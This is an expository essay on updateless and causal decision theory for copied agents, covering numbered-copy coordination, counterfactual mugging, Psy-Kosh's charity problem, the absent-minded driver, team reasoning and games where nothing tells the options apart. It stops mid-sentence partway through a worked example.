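Each copy works out afterwards which policy would have been best from the position they shared, so nobody needs to have chosen it at noon. The original could have been asleep then, or might never have heard of the game. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving as though it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand.

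Under CDT, by contrast, it matters a great deal when the agent chooses. If the agent knows that it will soon be copied and numbered, it can commit to "A if 1, B if 2" before it is copied, and its decision will cause both copies to follow that policy. After the copying, each copy can commit only itself, even if neither has looked at its number yet, because its decision no longer causally affects what the other does.

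The wiki article makes this point with Nesov's Counterfactual Mugging problem. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The article treats the prediction as a kind of copy, made by scanning the agent in detail. An agent following CDT will commit to paying if given the chance before the scan, because its decision then affects the scan's result. After the scan, it refuses to commit, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed.

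Counterfactual Mugging also shows that the copies' last shared state may not be early enough for judging policies under UDT. Suppose an agent sees the coin land on tails and is then copied. Both copies know the result, so they can agree on a policy of keeping the $100. But under UDT, they should judge policies by the beliefs they had before the toss, when paying on tails looked worthwhile. Going back that far matters because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. In the coffee-shop game, nothing depends on what the copies would have done in cases the original had ruled out by noon.

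### Was the fix necessary?

McAllister, who wrote the formal account of both versions, argued in an exchange with Dai and Nesov that an agent following UDT1.0 could solve the numbered-copies problem. UDT1.0 doesn't specify what the mathematical intuition contains, so he supplied one that works. Under it, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so they both get $10 and their beliefs turn out to be true.

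Nesov called this "cheating". McAllister had worked out the right answer himself and then given the agent beliefs that led to it. By giving it different beliefs, one could just as easily build an agent that follows UDT1.0 and makes the worst possible choice.

In reply, McAllister looked for conditions that would rule out bad beliefs without mentioning the right answer. He proposed three:

- The agent is certain what would follow from each of its outputs.
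- It gets the payoff that it expects from the output it actually gives.
- If someone reached in and changed one of its outputs while leaving everything else alone, the result would be what the agent had predicted for that output.

He checked the possible beliefs case by case and found that every set meeting all three conditions leads the copies to choose different options. If both were going to choose A, for example, the third condition would require copy 1 to know that switching to B would earn $10, and it would then switch.

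This answer is better than Nesov's objection might suggest, but it depends on a feature that Dai's game happens to have. Under McAllister's conditions, each copy correctly predicts the other's choice and holds it fixed while considering its own, so beliefs meet the conditions exactly when the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. In Dai's game, the only equilibria without randomness are the two in which the copies choose differently, and both give the best possible result. In the game with the coin and the choice of $10 or $20, an agent that always chooses $10 would also meet the conditions. On heads, it correctly predicts that it would say $10 on tails and that saying $20 would get it nothing. McAllister wasn't optimistic that his conditions would work in general.

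Even in Dai's game, two sets of beliefs pass, one for each way of assigning the options. McAllister suggested that the agent's builder could choose between them with an alphabetical tie-break. Nesov objected that a mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method of estimating what follows from what, so a builder can't choose one separately for every game. If the method can't determine what the other copy will do, its estimates should be uncertain.

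Nesov also doubted Dai's assumption that if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, then S(1) = B must imply S(2) = A. S(1) has only one real value, and a false statement implies anything, so Nesov saw no reason to expect the two implications to mirror each other. Because the numerals 1 and 2 differ, some detail of how the agent reasons might favour one assignment over the other. Dai answered that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1.0 that does.

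Dai's position is stronger. An agent following UDT1.0 might succeed if it happened to have the right beliefs, but the theory gives no reason to expect that it will. McAllister's builder gives the agent those beliefs by choosing an assignment for both copies at once, which is the step Dai added in UDT1.1.

### Two button games

In the discussion of the forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, its author, cousin_it, and the researcher Abram Demski later disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. Demski thought UDT1.1 was mainly a way of choosing the best equilibrium when a game has several, whereas an agent following UDT1.0 could get stuck in a poor one. cousin_it thought UDT1.1 only corrects how UDT1.0 handles observations, and described two games to separate the issues.

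In his first game, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. As in the game with the better coffee, there are two obvious equilibria, but cousin_it held that UDT1.0 is good enough to choose between them.

In his second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two buttons may be the same or different. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, yet cousin_it held that the game can't be solved without UDT1.1.

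Demski found both claims puzzling. He agreed that UDT1.0 could plausibly solve the first game, but only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated in a helpful way, which the theory doesn't guarantee. He didn't see why the second game was difficult, since obeying is better unless a player thinks that their own obedience makes the other player's less likely.

The payoffs support Demski even more strongly than this. A player who obeys wins at least $100, the amount both get if the other disobeys. A player who disobeys wins at most $100, and only if the other obeys. So even a player who was certain that the other would always do the opposite would be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and with any other belief about the link, obeying is better.

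Demski and cousin_it turned out to have different versions of UDT1.0 in mind. Demski's agent assigns probabilities to what the other player will do, while cousin_it's acts only on what it can prove. In cousin_it's versions, a UDT1.0 agent that has made an observation looks for proofs of statements such as "if all my instances that make this observation take this action, the payoff will be such-and-such", and a UDT1.1 agent looks for proofs about what happens if all its instances follow a given policy, whatever they observe.

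This explains both of his verdicts. In the first game, Alice and Bob observe the same thing, so a statement about everyone who makes that observation covers both of them. The agent can prove that if they all press button 2, each wins $200. In the second game, an agent told to press button 1 can suppose that everyone given that instruction obeys it. But this assumption doesn't cover the other player if that player was told to press button 2, so the agent can't easily prove what the payoff will be. It can prove that if everyone follows the policy "press the button you are told to press", each wins $500.

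On the same grounds, cousin_it argued that Dai's problem isn't about breaking ties. He imagined a version in which both copies prefer "A if 1, B if 2" to the reverse, so that one policy is best. An agent following UDT1.0 that needs a proof still can't choose, because it can't prove that any particular payoff follows from its own choice of A. An agent that works with probabilities might succeed if it assumes that the copies always choose differently, since copy 1 then does better with A and copy 2 with B. But if it assumes that they always choose the same option, both options still look worthless.

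cousin_it conceded that the difference between the two versions might blur for agents that use probabilities, and that nobody could be sure without a formal account of mathematical intuition. His two games do show that choosing an equilibrium and handling observations are separate problems, though both can occur in the same game. If Alice's room in the first game were red and Bob's were blue, a statement about everyone in a red room would no longer cover both players, and an agent relying on proofs would need to compare policies before it could choose the $200 over the $100. The game with the coin and the choice of $10 or $20 has the same structure, with heads and tails in place of red and blue.

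In the same discussion, cousin_it complained that functional decision theory, published after UDT1.1, had "mystifyingly" gone back to the approach of UDT1.0. The agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe chooses a function's output, which sounds like choosing one action at a time. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) instead interprets the theory as choosing the best decision rule to follow, although the calculation it describes compares the expected utilities of actions. The difference between these readings is worth $10 to each of the numbered copies. An agent that chooses only its output for the number 1 still has to work out what this implies for the number 2, while one that chooses a complete rule doesn't.

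Nesov accepted that comparing policies solves the numbered-copies problem, but he found the solution too easy. An agent that hasn't yet seen its number can settle what both copies will do, but he thought it was far less clear how a copy that has already read "1" could have any control over a copy that has read "2". Two agents that were never the same could face the same problem, and he expected that they should be able to solve it too, even with no earlier shared state to go back to.

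## Why each copy has reason to keep to the policy

Nesov wondered how a copy that has already read "1" could control a copy that has read "2", but it doesn't need to if they share a payoff. Copy 1 has worked out the same policy that copy 2 is working out, so it expects copy 2 to choose B and does best by choosing A. Even a causal theorist would agree. In every game with a shared payoff, a copy that expects the others to follow the best policy does best by following it too.

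Let *V*(π₁, π₂) be the copies' shared expected payoff when copy 1 follows π₁ and copy 2 follows π₂, calculated from the beliefs they had before observing anything. The pair of policies with the highest *V* is a Nash equilibrium. If copy 1 alone switches to another policy, the result is another pair, which can't have a higher *V*. Copy 1 therefore can't gain by switching, and neither can copy 2.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, call this point obvious and credit it to the economists Marschak and Radner (1972). The point depends on the copies sharing a payoff. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins' total is highest when both cooperate, but each could still get an extra $1,000 for herself by defecting.

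The proof also covers a copy that has already made its observation, because a switch can be as small as acting differently after one particular observation. Suppose the copies in the north-south town have settled on "always north", and one of them wakes in the south. If the other copy goes north regardless, walking north is worth 8.5 and staying in the south is worth −0.5, because the copies don't meet and the other may still have had to cross town. The copy therefore walks north. When a copy in this position compared whole policies after waking, it preferred "always south", by 9.5 to 8.5, but those figures assume that both copies switch.

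In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, cousin_it concluded from this that an agent with a shared payoff can follow the best policy unilaterally, without assuming that the other players use UDT. A commenter objected that the agent is at most justified in making that assumption, because following the best policy alone may be a mistake if the others have all settled on something else. cousin_it accepted the correction and said he kept changing his mind about the whole idea.

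I think the commenter is right, since the proof only shows what a copy should do if the other does its part. But cousin_it liked the result for a practical reason. He had told people for years that UDT was useless in real life, because an agent would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. He thought that with a shared payoff, the others need only be rational enough, since they have nothing to gain by cheating.

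### When the copies must share one policy

In the town, the best pair has both copies following the same policy, so the proof applies directly. In other games the best pair requires different policies, which copies that observe the same thing can't follow. Emmons and colleagues give an example with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both drive to the same place. If both must follow one policy, they do best when each tosses a fair coin, for an average payoff of 1.5.

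A lone taxi can't improve on this policy, because both destinations are worth 1.5 against a fair coin. In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan proved more generally that in a symmetric game with a shared payoff, the best policy for everyone to share is a Nash equilibrium, even if the players would do better still with different policies.

The proof has to be different, because a lone switch takes the players outside the set of common policies. For two copies, suppose that both follow π and that one of them could gain by switching alone to some other policy δ. Now let each copy, independently, follow δ with a small probability *e* and π otherwise. The shared payoff changes by

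2*e*(1 − *e*) × [*V*(δ, π) − *V*(π, π)] + *e*² × [*V*(δ, δ) − *V*(π, π)].

The first part covers the cases where exactly one copy switches, which is a gain by assumption, and the second covers the cases where both switch, which could be a disaster. But if *e* is one in a thousand, a single switch is about two thousand times as likely as a double one. If *e* is small enough, the gain outweighs the loss, so π can't have been the best common policy.

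This proof works only if each taxi can flip its own private coin. If the taxis had to choose a destination without randomizing, their best common policy would be worth 1, and either taxi could raise that to 2 by going the other way alone.

Emmons and colleagues use the same argument to prove a stronger result, that a common policy is an equilibrium even if it is only a local optimum. A policy is a local optimum if no small change made by all the players together would improve it. They also point out that the players' surroundings can differ. If each player is equally likely to end up in any of the possible situations, the game of choosing a policy beforehand is still symmetric, as it is in the north-south town.

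### Equilibria worth less than the best

The best policy is an equilibrium, but some worse policies are too. In the town, "go to the nearest shop" is worth 5, against 9 for "always north", yet a copy can't do better by abandoning it alone. The other copy is equally likely to be at either shop, so going somewhere farther away lengthens the walk without making a meeting more likely.

Both copies together can't improve on it with a small change either. Let *p* be the chance that a copy goes north when it wakes in the north, and *q* the chance that it goes north when it wakes in the south. Its overall chance of ending up in the north is *r* = (*p* + *q*)/2, and if both copies use the same *p* and *q*, the policy is worth

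10[*r*² + (1 − *r*)²] − 1 + *p* − *q*.

The part in brackets is the chance that they meet, and the rest is the average loss from crossing town. The "nearest shop" policy has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. If the copies keep *p* at 1 and raise *q*, the value becomes 5 − *q* + 5*q*².

| Chance of crossing from south to north | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 4.95 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 5.75 |
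| 100% | 9 |

When *q* is small, the extra walks leave the copies worse off, because they rarely walk enough to meet more often. At 20 per cent they are no better or worse off than before, and above that they are better off. A pair that tried only small changes to its habits would therefore conclude that the habits were fine.

Computer searches can get stuck in a similar way. Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions, then searched for the best common policy in two ways, by improving a policy step by step and by modelling how populations evolve. A single run found the best known solution up to 93 per cent of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24 per cent of the time in larger games and in games where the players had to match. Running a method ten times from different starting points and keeping the best result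 raised the success rate to at least 87 per cent.

Demski saw UDT1.1 as a way out of poor equilibria and gave the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, both hunt hares, even if they share everything they catch.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

Copies that start with the best policy can also talk themselves out of it. A forum user called Psy-Kosh invented a problem in which this happens to ten people who all want to help the same charity. They go into separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person chosen at random becomes a "decider". On tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider must answer "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Otherwise, it gets these amounts:

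| Deciders' answer | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Beforehand, the ten would settle on "nay". Suppose you are then in your room and learn that you are a decider. You were nine times as likely to be made a decider on tails as on heads, so you should now be 90 per cent confident that the coin landed tails. You calculate that "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, more than the $700 for "nay", so you switch. Every other decider makes the same calculation and also says "yea", and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

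In the north-south town, the copies updated on different observations and so went to different shops. Here, all the deciders have observed the same thing, so they switch together and end up in a worse equilibrium.

The 90 per cent is correct. If the game runs twenty times, with ten heads and ten tails, the experimenter will tell someone "you are a decider" 100 times, and 90 of those will be in games where the coin landed tails. But each game produces only one donation. If everyone says "yea", the ten tails games bring in $10,000, and a calculation that credits each decider with the full $1,000 counts this money nine times. Dividing each donation among the deciders who produced it corrects this. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are in the same proportion as $550 and $700.

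The calculation goes wrong by combining two assumptions that are harmless separately. It gives tails extra weight because there are more deciders on tails, and it assumes that all the deciders will change their answers together. Suppose you keep the 90 per cent but hold the others' answers fixed. If they will say "nay", switching to "yea" earns $100 on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of $10, so you stay with "nay". If they will say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70, so you stay with "yea". Both are therefore equilibria, but this doesn't determine which one to be in.

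Alternatively, you can assume that everyone changes together and leave the probability of heads at 50 per cent. Caspar Oesterheld described a rule of this kind for EDT in a comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016). Under this rule, an observation counts against a possible history only if nobody in that history makes it. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, somebody learns that they are a decider, so the probability stays at 50 per cent and "nay" has the higher expected payoff, $700 against $550.

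Another commenter pointed out that Oesterheld's rule doesn't help copies that observe different things, because each copy still takes for granted what the others will do. Oesterheld agreed and said he thought consistent preferences over whole policies required the view from before the observation. UDT starts from that view. Agents that follow it can accept that the coin probably landed tails, but they don't use this when they compare "yea" with "nay".

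### Deciding without settling the odds

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) also tries to find the right decision without first settling what the agent should believe. In his main example, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first awakening before the second. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say one half, while "thirders" say one third, because on average only one in three of her awakenings follows heads.

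Armstrong offers Sleeping Beauty a coupon each time she wakes, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she would pay for it. If she buys at price *x* and all the profits go to a single cause, she makes two purchases on tails and one on heads. Her expected profit is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average profit per awakening, the expected value is ½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*) = ½ − *x*, so she should pay no more than £½, as a halfer would. Both calculations use a probability of one half for tails and differ only in whether she totals or averages the profits.

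Psy-Kosh's charity gets a single donation however many deciders there are, so the amount isn't multiplied by the number of deciders. Under Armstrong's method, "nay" is the better answer because it yields $700, while "yea" yields an expected $550.

To count on each other, Armstrong's agents look for what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts which combinations of choices are possible, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For identical agents, "We will answer alike" is self-confirming, but "We will answer differently" is not, because two identical agents who believe it will still reach the same answer. Wei Dai's numbered copies reached the same answer in this way when they assumed that their choices always differed. An agent following anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximizes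 expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

cousin_it's complaint about functional decision theory, that it doesn't compare whole policies, covered Armstrong's theory too. Skipping that comparison does no harm in Psy-Kosh's problem, where all the deciders make the same observation. In the town, a linking between two copies who wake in the same district doesn't settle what a copy in the other district will do.

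### The absent-minded driver

Other writers have tried to get the best policy from CDT by choosing the right rule for self-location, that is, for judging where one is or which copy one is. The classic case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

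The driver is in much the same position as two copies with the same observation, except that the second copy acts only if the first continues. If he continues with probability *c* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*². Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives his best policy as continuing with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

If he doesn't randomize, he plans to keep driving, since 1 is better than 0. *Paradox of the absentminded driver* quotes Piccione and Rubinstein on what happens when he gets to an exit. Because his plan takes him past both exits, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. If he then reasons that he would have left at the first exit too, he concludes that he must be at the first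 exit now and should drive on after all.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that what matters when planning differs from what matters when acting, but that there is no paradox. The best policy with a coin, which is to continue two times in three, can be checked directly. A driver who follows it always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. If he is a thirder, he gives each exit a probability in proportion to how often he can expect to be there, so he is 60 per cent confident that he is at the first and 40 per cent confident that he is at the second.

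He then considers changing what he does now while sticking to the policy at the other exit:

- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Driving on from the first exit is worth 2, because he will then leave at the second one time in three. Driving on from the second is worth 1. Together, that makes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

Driving on and leaving have the same expected value, so the driver has no reason to abandon the policy. A halfer, however, would be two-thirds confident that he was at the first exit, so driving on would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3. A halfer following CDT would therefore want to drive on every time, giving up the best policy.

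Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a thirder following CDT always finds the best policy acceptable in problems like this. Taylor's post also sets out the result, for agents who can make several observations but remember none of the earlier ones. Taylor's proof resembles the one for copies that share a policy. If the agent could gain by switching to another action at one point, then taking that action slightly more often wherever it made the same observation would improve the whole policy.

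Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the approach to cases where something depends on the agent's choice without being an exact copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes. But if the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation inside the predictor, leaving the $1,000 might cause the predictor to fill the closed box. The agent's expected gain from leaving the $1,000 is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

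They show that self-locating beliefs of this kind make the best policy acceptable to CDT in a wide range of problems. This mainly requires that whatever depends on the agent's policy changes smoothly as the policy changes. In some problems with sudden jumps, no reasonable rule for self-location always works.

CDT may also accept worse policies. In one of their examples, the bank robber Dorothea chooses how likely she is to cooperate with her twin, whose chance of cooperating rises with hers along a curve. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, and CDT with their beliefs accepts it. But it also accepts a policy of never cooperating and one of cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst available to her.

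The driver can have this problem too. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. He should drive past both. But if his policy is to leave, he knows he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he drives on he will leave at the second and get nothing. So he leaves and gets 1.

Choosing a rule for self-location doesn't solve the coffee-shop game. Both copies exist and act exactly once whatever they do, so a halfer and a thirder have the same beliefs, and CDT still permits both copies to go to the worse shop. These results do show that an agent who has settled on the best policy need not see following it as a sacrifice.

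### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach reached much the same method by studying ordinary people. Both were interested in games like the one with the better coffee at A, where everybody can see what to do but standard game theory can't explain why. They proposed that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other person will probably do?" Someone who reasons as a member of a team looks for the best combination of actions and then does their own part in it.

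For copies with a shared payoff, this is the same as UDT's comparison of policies. A team member who knows they may wake in the north or the south can plan for both cases and follow the plan after waking.

Strangers need some reason to expect each other to think as team members. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology. People may come to see a situation as a problem for "us", especially when their interests obviously coincide, but they don't choose to. Sugden put more weight on assurance, saying that a person has reason to do their part only if they have grounds for thinking the others will do theirs. A copy that knows it is dealing with another copy gets this assurance from its own reasoning.

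Bacharach also considered teams in which some people might not reason this way. Suppose each of two people thinks as a team member with probability *w*, independently of the other, and otherwise goes to shop B out of habit. Meeting at A is worth 12 and meeting at B is worth 10. If team members plan to go to A, the expected payoff is 12*w*² + 10(1 − *w*)². If they plan to go to B, both people meet there and get 10. Going to A is the better plan only if *w* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

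But someone who notices that she is thinking as a team member might reason that the other person is doing the same with probability *w*, and will then follow the same plan, so going to A is worth 12*w*. This is more than 10 whenever *w* is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If *w* is 87 per cent, she now expects 10.44 from the plan to go to A, but she would have expected only 9.25 before she knew how she was going to think. She has repeated the deciders' mistake, because two people notice that they are thinking as team members when the plan succeeds, and only one does when it fails. Team reasoners, like copies, need to choose their plan using the probabilities they had before making such an observation.

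### Copies that mind only their own walk

So far, each copy has cared as much about the other's walk as about its own. Now suppose that each copy gets 5 from a meeting and loses 1 if it has to cross town, but doesn't care how far the other walks. Before waking, each expects 4.5 from "always north", 4.5 from "always south" and 2.5 from "nearest shop", so both would accept "always north".

A self-centred copy that wakes in the south would rather both went south, since it would then get 5 instead of 4, and one that wakes in the north would rather both went north. Copies with a shared payoff had a similar disagreement, but only because neither knew where the other was. If they learned that there was one in each district, they would agree that each shop was worth 9. Self-centred copies would still disagree even if they knew everything, because each wants the other to do the walking.

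The copy in the south still has a selfish reason to keep to the policy, even if it dislikes the choice of shop. If the copy in the north stays there, the copy in the south gets 4 by walking and 0 by staying. Emmons and colleagues also show that when the players' payoffs differ only slightly, no player can gain more than a little by leaving the best common policy.

Self-interest doesn't always give a copy enough reason to keep to the policy. In a two-person version of Counterfactual Mugging, an experimenter tosses a coin to pick one of two selfish copies and asks it for $100. If it pays, the other copy gets $10,000. Before the toss, each copy expects to gain ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 if both follow the policy of paying when asked. After the toss, the copy that is asked to pay gets nothing for its $100, so it needs a reason other than self-interest. If the copies shared a payoff, it would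 be glad to pay, because together they would be $9,900 better off.

One reason to keep to the policy is that both copies wanted it when neither knew which of them would have to pay. Two copies who keep to such policies will on average be much richer than two who don't. Armstrong defends consistency over time with a similar argument. An agent can commit itself by leaving money in escrow, making a public promise, or simply deciding to be consistent. Agents who can't keep to their plans may lose money to anyone who can predict how their preferences will change.

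But Armstrong makes an exception for future selves with different preferences, and he thinks that selfish copies do have different preferences, even though they would describe them in the same words. He compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". For selfish agents, he relies on another principle, that agents should decide alike in any two situations with the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs for each agent. He considers this the least intuitive of his principles, and admits that a causal decision theorist could object that it assumes EDT without saying so. He replies that one could think of it as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow.

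Even a selfish copy's goals can be unclear. In Armstrong's version with newly created people, heads produces either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, and tails produces both. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, the coupon is worth £2/3 to her. If she also cares about the person with the same mind who would have existed in her place on heads, it is worth £1/2. Similarly, a copy that has to pay $100 might care about the person it would have been if the coin had landed the other way, or might regard that person as a stranger.

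The argument against paying is that the copy now knows which one it is, its $100 will go towards someone it doesn't care about, and that it would once have agreed to this gives it no reason to want it now. Pointing out that the policy was the best one beforehand doesn't answer this, because the dispute is over whether the earlier point of view should still count. A commenter on Taylor's post who preferred the earlier point of view wanted to defend it without assuming it, and suggested, among other reasons, that an agent who takes that point of view has no motive to rewrite itself or hide evidence from itself.

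I think this is a good reason to become an agent that pays, if one can do so before the toss, but it is less persuasive to a selfish copy that already has the bill. Two copies who want to meet for coffee don't need to settle this, because even the one with the longer walk would rather go than drink alone.

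## When nothing tells the shops or the copies apart

The policies so far all relied on labels that both copies understood in the same way. "Always north" requires the copies to agree on which way is north, and "A if 1, B if 2" requires names for the shops and numbers for the copies. Without such labels, exact copies can fail at games that look no harder than the ones they won earlier. UDT doesn't solve this, because it only picks the best policy available, and here the best policy isn't very good.

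### Two cafés on one street

Two identical cafés without signs face each other halfway along a street. The two copies enter the street from opposite ends, which look the same. Each copy has a café on each side, but one copy's left is the other's right. Meeting is worth 10, as before.

If both copies go left, or both go right, they end up in different cafés. A more elaborate rule doesn't help, because it still sends both copies left or both right. Every deterministic rule therefore scores 0, and the copies can work this out before they set off.

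They do better with private coins. If each copy goes left with probability *p*, they meet when one goes left and the other goes right, which has probability

2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)².

The square can't be negative, so the copies can't meet more than half the time, and a fair coin reaches that limit. Their expected payoff is then 5, the same as for two strangers tossing coins in the basic game. Tossing more coins or using the results in a more complicated way can't raise it. Any such procedure sends each copy left with the same overall probability *p*, independently of the other, so the formula still applies.

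The coins have to be private. If both copies use last night's lottery numbers to choose, they both go left or both go right, and they miss each other.

### Two shops, one errand

In the next case, the shops have their names again, but the copies now want to go to different shops. Shop A sells the coffee, shop B sells the cake, and both are about to close. The outcome is worth 10 if the copies split up and 0 if they go to the same shop. The copies have identical cards and no numbers.

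The shops' names don't help when the copies need to go to different shops, because any deterministic rule sends both copies to the same one, for a payoff of 0. If each copy goes to A with probability *p*, they go to different shops with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is again at most one half. The self-driving taxis that had to serve two destinations faced this problem. Larger groups do worse. For example, three copies that need to reach three different shops succeed at most 2 times in 9.

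The street with the unmarked cafés would have been ideal for this errand, since two copies who both keep left end up in different cafés. In the same way, drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left, because each driver's left is the other's right.

| Without coins or numbers | Both copies use the same names | One copy's left is the other's right |
|---|---|---|
| They want to meet | Always succeed | Always fail |
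| They want to separate | Always fail | Always succeed |

With fair private coins, the copies would succeed half the time in all four cases.

### What counts as a distinguishing fact

If one of the cafés on the street has a blue door, both copies can go there and be sure to meet, provided each can see the door and knows that the other can. A street name painted on one side would work as well. So would numbering the copies, because "left if 1, right if 2" takes both to the same café. On the errand, a blue door doesn't help, and the copies need a difference between them, such as the numbers on Wei Dai's copies.

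Identical shops can still differ in how they are arranged. Alpern (2013), in *Ten Open Problems in Rendezvous Search*, imagines identical cafés on both banks of the Danube and remarks that having more cafés on one bank than the other could help people coordinate. With three cafés on one bank and one on the other, two copies can meet at the lone café.

The copies must differ, and each must be able to tell from its own observation how it differs from the other. Suppose the cards on the errand carry serial numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, with no number used twice. The copies have different numbers, but a policy has to assign a shop to each number without knowing the other one. The best policy sends 500 of the numbers to each shop, and two different numbers then lead to different shops with probability 500/999, barely better than a coin flip. If the only numbers were 1 and 2, a copy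 that read 1 would know the other had read 2, so a policy could always send them to different shops.

Copies in different places will usually see something they can use as a coin flip. Suppose one copy can count the pigeons outside its window, and the count is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the other copy sees. Then the rule "A if odd, B if even" is worth 5. Copies are limited to 0 only when their surroundings match in every detail they could use.

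### The same table, with the names switched

The street and the basic coffee-shop game have the same payoff table, except that one copy's two labels are swapped. The swap makes no difference in classical game theory, yet the copies always win one game and, without coins, always lose the other. In *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, Bunthut uses this to challenge superrationality and the theories that generalize it. The post compares its penny-matching game with one in which the copies win by naming different sides.

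Bunthut accepts the copies' reasoning in both games and concludes that reasoning about copies breaks a rule the old game theory satisfied, though people had hoped it would make game theory tidier. No improved theory can fix this, because two exact copies will lose the second game whatever theory they follow.

One commenter replied that mathematicians can define "the same game" so that the pair no longer counts as the same. Bunthut objected that this explains nothing, because someone could use the same defense for the claim that the right move in the prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots.

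Another commenter thought the apparent difference came from asking what would happen if one copy named heads and the other tails, which can't occur. A superrational agent has only two outcomes to consider in each game. Both are wins in the matching game, and both are losses in the game that rewards differing. Bunthut answered that an outcome doesn't have to be possible for us to describe its payoff. We can still say that the copies would win if they differed, just as we can say what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

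A third reply asked whether the two players and their surroundings are physically the same, as far as the players can tell. If they can see that one is player 1 and the other is player 2, they can choose different sides of the penny. The commenter recommended correlated equilibria, in which each player receives an outside signal and none gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is an example, since it stops one driver while letting the other through. Without one, players may find some other signal, and the commenter suggested this could explain why people once consulted entrails.

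Bunthut pointed out that visible numbers create a problem for the theory. Twins in the prisoner's dilemma are supposed to cooperate because they must act alike, but if they can see their numbers, one could cooperate while the other defects. This matters less for copies with a shared payoff, because they will only use the numbers when it helps them both.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate two ways of switching names. A theorist can switch the labels in the table, which changes nothing in the copies' rooms or in what they do. Someone can also go into one room and swap the words on the buttons. Copies who both press "heads" will then press different buttons, so the swap can decide whether they win. The payoff table contains everything that matters for strangers, because nothing ties one player's "heads" to the other's, but for copies it leaves out which option the other copy takes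 when this copy takes a given one. Sunspots have no such effect on the prisoner's dilemma, so the comparison with them fails. But Bunthut is right that the payoff table alone isn't enough to work out what copies should do.

### Schwarz's puzzle

In other games, the copies do best by differing but still get something if they match. Schwarz posed such a game in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, a blog post from early 2008. Both players receive the amount shown.

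| | Second player chooses 1 | Second player chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |
| First player chooses 2 | 2 | 1 |

The players know that they are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe. They will therefore make the same choice and get either 0 or 1, so option 2 seems the obvious choice. Schwarz found this more obvious than the case for leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is never wrong.

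If the duplicates had private coins, they could do slightly better. When each chooses option 1 with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

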